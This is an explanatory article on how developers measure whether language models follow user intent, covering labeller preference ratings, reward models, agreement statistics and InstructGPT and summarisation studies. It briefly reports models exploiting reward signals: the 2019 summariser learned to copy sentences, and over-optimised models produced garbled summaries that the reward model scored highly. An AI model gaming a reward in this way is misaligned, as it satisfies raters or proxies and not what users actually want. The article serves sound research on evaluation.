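# Measuring whether a model follows user intent: labeller preference ratings and tests on held-out labellers

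## Who writes the prompt, who rates the answer, and what is counted

A language model produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. To check whether a model does what users want, the companies that build it commonly pay people, called labellers, to read a prompt, compare two answers and pick the better one. Each such judgement is a preference rating. Developers also use the ratings to train the model to produce more of the kind of answer that labellers picked. Since the labeller usually did not write the prompt and will never use the answer, the rating is one person's estimate of what somebody else wanted.

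*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Is coffee good for you?" to illustrate the difficulty. A model might reply with a paragraph on antioxidants and mental alertness, which would be wrong for people with certain health conditions. Suppose the user has high blood pressure and wants to know whether to give up a second cup. A healthy labeller sees only the prompt and two answers, a list of benefits and a shorter reply that begins by asking about blood pressure. The labeller may reasonably choose the list, because many people who ask this have no such condition. The company might prefer a third answer that hedges and suggests seeing a doctor, because it worries about giving medical advice to strangers. All three have understood the prompt, but it is underspecified, meaning that it omits a fact about the user on which the best answer depends. Giving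 evaluators such facts can change which of two models they prefer.

Three parties shape every such measurement. The prompt writer, or user, knows what the request was for. The labeller reads the request afterwards and rates the answers. The researcher, who usually works for the developer, selects the prompts, hires the labellers, writes the instructions on what "better" means and decides what to count. One person can fill two of these roles, as when researchers rate answers themselves or users rate their own conversations. Researchers can use such experiments to see how far the parties differ.

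### What counts as the user's intent

Most of this work starts from the definition of user intent in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), where OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a model they trained on the ratings of about 40 contractors. They wanted a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention, which they divided into explicit and implicit parts. The explicit part is the instruction, so a user who asks for an answer in two paragraphs should get two paragraphs. The implicit part is what users want without asking for it, such as truthfulness and the absence of bias, toxicity and other harm.

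These implicit intentions are general standards that the researchers expected any user to share. A labeller can check an answer for false statements without knowing who asked. The coffee drinker's blood pressure is also unstated, but it is a fact about one writer that no general standard would reveal. For such cases, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to infer the writer's intent as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They conceded that because the labellers were not the users, they could interpret a prompt differently from how its writer meant it. User intent, in the full sense, is what the prompt writer wanted, whether or not the prompt states it.

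OpenAI has since moved its stated aim closer to that full sense. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and put faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but the company also wants its models to understand intentions and values well enough to act sensibly where the instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations, stored memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a person intends and prefers. A record that the user takes blood pressure medication would be an example of such context.

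*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite failures. In one, the model follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". In the other, it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, raise that information where appropriate, and leave the decision to the user. For the coffee question, the model would mention blood pressure or ask about it, without assuming either way.

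Mowshowitz considers the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy, but it makes measurement harder than the 2022 definition did. An outside labeller can check whether an answer has two paragraphs, and often whether it is true, but seldom has the user's history and cannot find out what the user would say after hearing about an overlooked risk. The labeller's preference rating is also a form of immediate approval from a stranger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so some way to measure the shortfall is still needed.

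### From one comparison to a trained model

Developers turn ratings into behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides the basic recipe into three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to respond to requests at all. Ouyang and colleagues did this with example answers that labellers had written.
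2. Labellers compare answers, and the developer trains a second model on their choices. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that labellers would be likely to choose.
3. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise.

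From the third step on, no human needs to look at each answer, because the reward model stands in for the labellers, who themselves stand in for the users. The method relies on comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The link between a comparison and a reward is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. It assigns each answer a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a reward r, the formula becomes:

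P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the difference is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, a labeller should choose A about 73% of the time; if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

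The developer trains the reward model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded choices. Suppose the reward model scores the list of coffee benefits 1 point above the reply that asks about blood pressure. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the list and 1.31 if the labeller chose the question about blood pressure. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Over many thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

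The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who wrote the prompt. The formula also treats labellers' choices as noisy readings of a single scale of quality. If seven labellers in ten prefer the list and three prefer the question, the reward model can only score the list higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It cannot show that the list suits most writers and could mislead a few. Lambert says more generally that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number, and that low agreement among the people who supplied the data may mask differences in context between users.

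The third step then magnifies the majority's choice, because the algorithm maximises reward rather than reproducing the 70/30 split in its training data. A penalty for departing from the model of the first step limits this effect. Ouyang and colleagues included it to keep the language model from over-exploiting the reward model's scores. The size of the effect depends on the penalty's weight, usually written β. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e raised to the reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.1 and a difference of about 0.85, a model that began by giving the two replies equally often would end by giving the list about 4,800 times for every time it asked about blood pressure. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it can still turn a modest lead among labellers into nearly uniform behaviour towards users.

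### Counting wins and counting agreement

The usual summary of a preference test is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. If labellers see 200 pairs and choose the new model's answer in 124, its win rate is 62%. Researchers have to name the opponent, because the same model will score higher against a weak opponent than a strong one. Ouyang and colleagues chose an opponent whose performance fell near the middle of the group they were testing.

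The win rate also depends on how researchers count ties. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, it is 50% of all comparisons if ties count as zero, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if researchers discard the ties. All three rules are defensible, so readers cannot compare win rates across papers without knowing which rule each paper used.

A win rate of 62% can also arise in two different ways. Labellers may all agree that the new model gave the better answer to 62 prompts in 100 and the worse answer to the other 38, in which case a researcher can identify where the model does well and where it fails. Or labellers may split 62 to 38 on every prompt, so that 38% of them prefer the other model's answer each time. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several ratings of the same pair of answers and a measure of inter-labeller agreement.

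Percentage agreement is the simplest measure. If two labellers rate the same 100 pairs and make the same choice on 76, they agree 76% of the time. In the two situations above, two randomly chosen labellers would agree 100% of the time in the first and about 53% in the second.

With more than two labellers there is more than one way to count. Malaviya and colleagues take the majority's choice on each example and report the share of ratings that match it, so that a two-to-one split counts as about 67% agreement. Counted by pairs of labellers, the same split scores 33%, since only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The gap is large enough to mislead. Three people tossing coins between two answers would average 75% by the majority method and 50% by the pairwise one. (Malaviya and colleagues also let evaluators declare a tie, which lowers the score that guessing would earn.)

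Chance-corrected statistics address the problem of lucky matches. The best known is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that the two labellers who agreed on 76 pairs each chose the new model 80 times and the old one 20 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both pick the new model on 64% of pairs and both pick the old one on 4%, which gives 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Most of their agreement came from a shared general preference for the new model rather than from judging particular answers alike.

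Kappa for preference data also depends on how the choices are recorded. Researchers normally shuffle which answer appears on the left, so if they record choices as "left" and "right" instead of "new" and "old", each labeller will have picked each side about half the time. Chance agreement then falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.52, even though the judgements are the same. Many papers give only the raw percentage. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers whose ratings trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%.

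### Other labellers, and the people who asked

Agreement measures how consistently labellers judge, so it can't confirm that they understood what the writer wanted. Ten labellers may all choose the list of coffee benefits because they made the same sensible guess about the writer, and that guess could still be wrong even with a kappa of 1. Low agreement is also ambiguous. It may come from careless work, real differences in taste, or a prompt so vague that each labeller imagined a different writer.

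When a developer reports that labellers prefer its new model, the result may not hold for other labellers. A model trained on the ratings of 40 people may have learned to suit their particular tastes, such as a liking for long answers or a cheerful tone. The developer can test this by hiring held-out labellers, who supplied none of the training data, and checking whether they also prefer the new model. If they do, the model has learned something more widely shared than its training labellers' own tastes.

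Held-out labellers cannot show whether the result holds for the people who wrote the prompts. When they read a five-word prompt about coffee, they know no more about the writer's health than the first group of labellers did. Adding a thousand more labellers would make the estimate of what labellers prefer more precise, but it wouldn't show what the writer wanted. That evidence has to come from first-party ratings, in which people judge either answers to their own prompts or conversations they took part in. Researchers can then compare these with third-party ratings from people who only read the same text afterwards.

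## Summarising Reddit posts: labellers compared with researchers

OpenAI's researchers tried preference ratings on summaries before applying them to general requests. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People who write long Reddit posts often add their own summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), which the researchers could compare with the model's. Labellers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices, using a four-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

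By majority vote of three, labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the poster's own on 96% of Reddit posts, and to the human-written reference on 84% of news articles. But the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It reused the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but of almost none that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Labellers preferred an even simpler summary, the first three sentences of the post, to the trained model's on 55% of posts and to the poster's own on 97%.

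Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned to imitate posters' summaries. Under the labellers' instructions, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one adds information. The instructions didn't mention copying. The labellers may have simply followed them, and the model may have learned to copy because that was the safest way to produce summaries the labellers preferred.

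Labellers also preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries written by people. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers said they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labellers had been rating something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Labellers wanted to work quickly, and a copied sentence is quick to check, so they could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

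The researchers inferred this shortcut from the results without watching anyone work. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues observed reading more directly by blurring the text on screen, so that 300 paid annotators had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. The annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, and went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases. They were choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies rather than comparing summaries, so the experiment can't confirm the copying rule, but it does show that paid raters skip some of the reading.

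Ziegler and colleagues also had two of their own number label 100 of the Reddit queries that several labellers had already answered. With four options, random choices would match 25% of the time. The researchers matched each other 61% of the time (±5 points) and labellers matched each other 46% (±2), but a researcher and a labeller matched only 38% (±5). (The main text gives 46% for researchers with labellers, which the detailed table in the appendix lists as labellers with each other.)

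On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, as they would if they had their own standard. If they had shared the researchers' standard but applied it carelessly, the agreement rate for mixed pairs should have fallen between the rates for two labellers and two researchers. That happened on a simpler task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where mixed pairs agreed 44% of the time and the other two rates were 62% and 38%. The Reddit result is only suggestive, because the margins are wide and all the summaries in this check came from the model before training.

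Scale's quality control may have missed the problem for the same reason. The company tested freelancers mainly on examples where several trusted labellers had agreed, with only occasional checks against the researchers' labels. If the trusted labellers shared a shortcut, a freelancer who used it would have passed. The model did learn what its labellers chose. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate such a model with the same workforce, because a high score shows that the model fits those labellers but not whether they were judging the right thing.

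### Training labellers to agree with researchers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to close the gap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In 2019 the researchers had collected labels continuously while the model trained, and often discovered bad work only after the model had learned from it. This time they collected labels in large batches. They also dealt with labellers directly. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they no longer earned more by hurrying.

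According to the appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements and drafted instructions. New labellers then did paid training on a shared set of examples. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices. OpenAI used this form of screening again for InstructGPT.

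The new instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. A summary made of true but trivial sentences would fail on essence. Labellers also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice ambiguity. About 10–20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers monitor agreement throughout the project. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

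The table gives the resulting agreement on Reddit summaries. Every comparison had two options, and the margins are one standard error.

| Comparisons | Labeller with labeller | Labeller with researcher | Researcher with researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from one supervised model | 69% ± 2% | 77% ± 2% | 73% ± 4% |
| All reward-model training data | 72% | 73% ± 3% | not reported |
| Final evaluation | 73% ± 2% | 73% ± 3% | not reported |

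The first row uses summaries from a model trained only to imitate posters' summaries, because the researchers had labelled the most pairs from that model. It supports the paper's main claim about its data, that labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. It doesn't show that labellers did better, because the 95% interval for the researchers' 73% runs from about 65% to 81%, and the labellers' rate across the whole training set was lower than in this row, at 73%.

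Correcting for chance allows a rough comparison with 2019, when labellers had four options. If chance agreement was 25% in 2019 and 50% in 2020, kappa between labellers and researchers rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, while kappa between researchers changed little, from 0.48 to 0.46. The summaries differed between the two years, and the 2020 figures leave out pairs on which either person was indifferent, but such a large rise suggests that the labellers had moved towards the researchers' standard.

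The researchers' standard also varied. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of the standard they taught labellers was therefore a consensus they had reached through discussion.

Measuring agreement was more useful for training labellers than for deciding which labels to discard. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Dropping labels that labellers had marked as less confident made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding, 2023) likewise found that reward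 models for summarisation were more accurate when trained on examples with a range of agreement. Comparisons that labellers disagree on can still provide information about which summary is better.

### Whether length or copying explained the preference

With the new data, labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the posters' own 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated posters, and about 70% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the improvement with model size using openly available models. After the 2019 result, though, a high win rate alone was weak evidence of good summaries.

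Length could partly explain the models' win rates, since labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models had learned to write up to the limit. Stiennon and colleagues had already restricted the posters' summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The larger model's rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-only model of the same size.

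The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than the labellers were. The researchers had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. The share was 46% for the larger feedback-trained model and 49% for its imitation-only counterpart, so training on ratings had not produced another model that copied its summaries from the post. A judge who always picked the summary that copied more would have agreed with labellers on 58% of the pairs in the table's first row, well below the 69% rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

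Better labelling doesn't explain all of the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated human summaries, and in 2019 that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%. The labellers' ratings are more direct evidence that the labelling had changed. In 2019 labellers had preferred simple extracts from Reddit posts to the posters' own summaries, but they now rated such extracts poorly, although the researchers had by then also filtered out many of the posters' weak summaries.

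On news articles, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, and this time the researchers largely agreed with them. The researchers reread the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had most strongly preferred the first three sentences. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point and ten contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news editors had written them as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. Some of the labelling that looked lazy in 2019 may have been a sensible reaction to poor reference summaries.

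Later work suggests that a preference for longer summaries is hard to remove from open-ended ratings. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found that when annotators rated news summaries without a reference, their scores closely followed preferences they held regardless of the article, and those preferences favoured longer summaries. As an alternative, they broke a reference summary into single facts and asked annotators which ones appeared in the model's summary. Annotators agree well on that task, but the reference then determines which facts count as important, and Liu and colleagues took some of their data from the news collection whose references Stiennon and colleagues had found inadequate.

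As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, labellers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to their preferences. One summary of a post about taking up gymnastics at 28 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Labellers could detect this failure because the model had departed from their preferences, but their ratings did not reveal the problem with the 2019 copying model, which had matched them.

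### Whose judgement counted

Stiennon and colleagues defined their target as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they considered a label good if a researcher would have given the same one. To choose between reward models, they used only labels that they expected to match their own choices about 80% of the time.

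This weakens agreement as a check on the final result. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that the final ratings seemed to come from the same labellers who had supplied the training data, which favours a model tuned to their choices. The 73% agreement with researchers in the final evaluation partly answers this objection, because the researchers could have rejected what the labellers liked, as they did in 2019. But the researchers had trained those labellers to share their standard, so the two groups' judgements were not independent. Neither paper reports a test on held-out labellers.

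The researchers didn't ask Reddit readers which summaries they found useful. The posters wrote the posts and the summaries that the model had to beat, but they didn't rate any summaries either. In one comparison that the researchers picked out as a hard case, a woman planning her wedding wrote that her mother had left when she was 14, that she feared crying over this while trying on dresses with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was causing trouble. Four labellers chose a summary that mentioned the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly said she doubted whether to try dresses on. Three chose one that correctly reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law but left out the rest. The poster could have said which worry she most wanted help with.

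The researchers thought the choice of judge mattered less here than elsewhere, because deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward". For tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. They said that people from groups affected by the technology should help define good behaviour and be hired as labellers.

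## InstructGPT: contractors rate prompts written by OpenAI's customers

With InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers moved from summaries, which they trusted themselves to judge, to whatever customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Nearly half the prompts asked the model to write something, such as an advertisement or a story. The rest included factual questions, brainstorming and chat.

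### Choosing the prompts and the labellers

OpenAI showed Playground customers a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The researchers left out requests sent by customers' finished products, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most about 200 per customer. They split the prompts by customer, so nobody who wrote a training prompt also wrote a test prompt. This meant a model could not score well just by having seen the same customer's earlier requests. The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, and half were 49 tokens or shorter.

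Labellers made up the prompts for the first InstructGPT model themselves, because few customers were yet writing plain instructions. Their prompts still account for 89% of those used for the example answers in the first training step. They make up only 20% of the prompts in the reward model's training data, so that model learned mostly from ratings of answers to customers' prompts. The final reinforcement learning step used customers' prompts only.

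The researchers hired their 40 or so contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, after screening a larger pool in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
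3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used these replies to assemble a team that covered many areas.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. The cutoff for rankings was fairly demanding, since researchers had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time on summaries. But no test compared a candidate's reading of a prompt with what its writer had meant, so a candidate who guessed at customers' wishes just as the researchers did would have passed even if those guesses were wrong.

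### From one reading of a prompt to 36 comparisons

Labellers first judged each answer separately. They gave it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, gave harmful advice or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training.

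Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The 33,207 prompts in the training set would therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before subtracting ties. Collecting them one pair at a time would have taken far longer.

These comparisons are not independent, however. When the researchers shuffled them all into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer turned up in as many as eight comparisons. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss:

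loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The sum runs over the pairs, and the fraction in front gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as one with four. The averaging can't correct a labeller's mistake about the prompt. If the labeller ranks nine answers about coffee on the assumption that the writer is healthy, all 36 comparisons rest on that assumption. A second labeller might have read the prompt differently, but the researchers had only one person label most comparisons to save money.

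### What the 85% measures

The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters and was built from GPT-3. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to treat prompts as requests. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers put a "few-shot" prefix before each prompt, with examples that steered GPT-3 towards following instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to this version 71% of the time (±4 points). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and they chose the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Because the reward model predicts labellers' preferences, this version of GPT-3 was also tuned slightly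 towards them.

The contractors who gave these ratings came from the team that wrote the example answers and ranked the training data. Neither figure includes ratings from customers. The 85% measures the contractors' preference for InstructGPT's answers to prompts from customers whose prompts the model had not trained on. In a separate test, labellers who had supplied no training data gave similar results.

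The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the evaluation, labellers could prefer a more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not meant for a high-stakes field such as medicine or lending. If a customer asked for a glowing review of a restaurant they had never visited, a labeller in training would have had reason to rank the most convincing review highest, but in the evaluation should probably have preferred an answer that declined to make up an experience there.

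The change makes the win rate a less direct measure of whether the model does what users want. Ouyang and colleagues count truthfulness among the things users want without asking, but this customer wants the invention. The change also slightly strengthens the result, since the model was trained under one set of priorities and won under another. It probably altered few rankings, because harmful or offensive answers to customers' prompts were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models. Where the priorities did conflict, InstructGPT followed the ones it was trained under. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

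### What labellers could not know about customers

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller's reading of a prompt could differ from what the customer intended. This could easily happen with the sample prompts they wrote to resemble real requests. One is "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" A labeller can check that the list has ten entries and that the books exist, but doesn't know which ones the customer has already read. Another is a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for "my career" that doesn't name the career.

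Labellers marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of test prompts. The share of prompts that left out something important was probably higher, because labellers can only report gaps they notice. The request for science fiction books, for example, seems clear despite what it leaves out.

The instructions for the final evaluation filled some of these gaps with general rules. Labellers were to favour answers to the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and not to assume that "football" meant the American game. They were also to mark down answers that invented context, such as a polite email reply that said the sender was busy this week but free next weekend when the prompt had only asked for a polite reply. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. That is a reasonable fallback, but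 it replaces the customer's preference with the labeller's.

Labellers also couldn't see how an answer would be used. For a time the researchers asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about use. An abusive message would be harmful from a customer service chatbot but useful to someone building a filter for such messages. Many customers were developers whose own users would read the answers, and those users might not want the same things as the developers. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

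They list four influences on what the model learned to prefer:

- the labellers, who wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs;
- the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a chat room;
- the customers, whose prompts determined which tasks the model practised;
- the way OpenAI had admitted customers, from a waiting list that began with its own employees and so leaned towards their networks.

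Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous, voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. The sample is so small that each person accounts for about five percentage points, and those who didn't reply may have differed. The paper has no matching survey of customers, so we can't tell from these figures how far labellers and customers differed.

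### Whose judgement the labellers stood in for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what role a labeller's judgement is supposed to play, and distinguishes three possible roles. These have different implications when labellers and researchers disagree, for example if labellers prefer the list of coffee's benefits while researchers prefer the answer that hedges and suggests seeing a doctor.

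If the labellers' role is *extension*, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule them. If their role is *evidence*, they tell the designers something new, either about a fact, such as coffee's effect on blood pressure, or about what a community believes or prefers. The designers should then treat disagreement with the labellers as a reason to think again. If the labellers hold *authority*, they have standing to decide as a representative group of the public, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". The designers then have reason to accept the labellers' choice even if they think it is mistaken.

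How a developer should hire and check labellers depends on their role. If they are an extension of the developer, it should hire people who reproduce its own choices and test them against its own labels. Labellers who provide evidence about facts need expertise. Those who provide evidence about a community's preferences should resemble that community, and the developer should preserve their disagreements. If labellers have authority, they should also be representative, and dismissing those who disagree with the designers would undermine the reason for consulting them.

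Coyne places InstructGPT and both of OpenAI's summarisation papers under extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also hired labellers partly for agreeing with them, and scored candidates' written answers by their own standard. The finished model's hedging offers some support for Coyne's reading. One example is its answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, which was that nobody could accurately predict what would happen. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their own instruction to reward humility about what is known, which would mean that their views had reached the model through the labellers.

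But the sentence Coyne quotes is the second item in the list of four influences, and the first is that the model is aligned to the labellers' preferences. The list describes what shaped the model, which may differ from what the researchers were aiming for. Elsewhere they say that they aligned the model to "the inferred user intention". They also told labellers to work out what the writer wanted, a question of fact on which the researchers had no special authority. On this reading, the labellers were supplying evidence about what the writer wanted. If a labeller in Manila correctly guesses that a customer's question about football concerns soccer, a researcher who overrules the guess has made a mistake.

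Coyne's framework can accommodate this, because designers may themselves want the model to track some outside standard. Coyne says such a developer should choose labellers for their ability to track that standard, not for their agreement with the developer. OpenAI's aim seems to fit this description, but its screening doesn't. The researchers measured how well candidates agreed with the researchers' own judgements, and did not compare the labellers' guesses with customers' accounts of what they had wanted. Coyne's classification therefore describes the procedure better than the aim. The authority role fits neither the procedure nor the aim, since 40 contractors chosen in this way represent no wider public, and Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that labellers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences.

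Coyne also objects that an instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves labellers unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. All 19 respondents to the survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, which is some evidence against this objection. However, labellers can each feel sure of the task while understanding it differently, and Coyne suggests that many could not put the ambiguity into words.

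### How companies collect and check ratings now

Lambert says developers now buy ratings from a specialist supplier. The developer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches. Ideally, labellers compare answers from the model being trained, because ratings of other models' answers are less useful. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred when they train the model.

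AI models now supply some of the ratings too. The split between human and AI ratings at leading companies is unknown, though Lambert says these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Some teams do describe their procedures. *PLLuM* (2025) describes how the developers of a family of Polish models selected outside labellers through sample tasks, including writing a good answer where the model's were inadequate, and then trained and monitored them.

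The labellers increasingly include professionals. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise $400 an hour to attorneys, and platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. A lawyer can spot a legal error that an InstructGPT contractor would have missed, but knows no more than the contractor about what a particular client left out of the question.

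Other work still resembles the InstructGPT arrangement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language article, follows a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya. On one project she wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. On the next she rated real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and instruction-following. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Her training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. On the first project, at least, nobody had told her whose model she was training or why, whereas InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers questions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, describes complaints including unclear evaluation metrics,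 time pressure and inadequate training.

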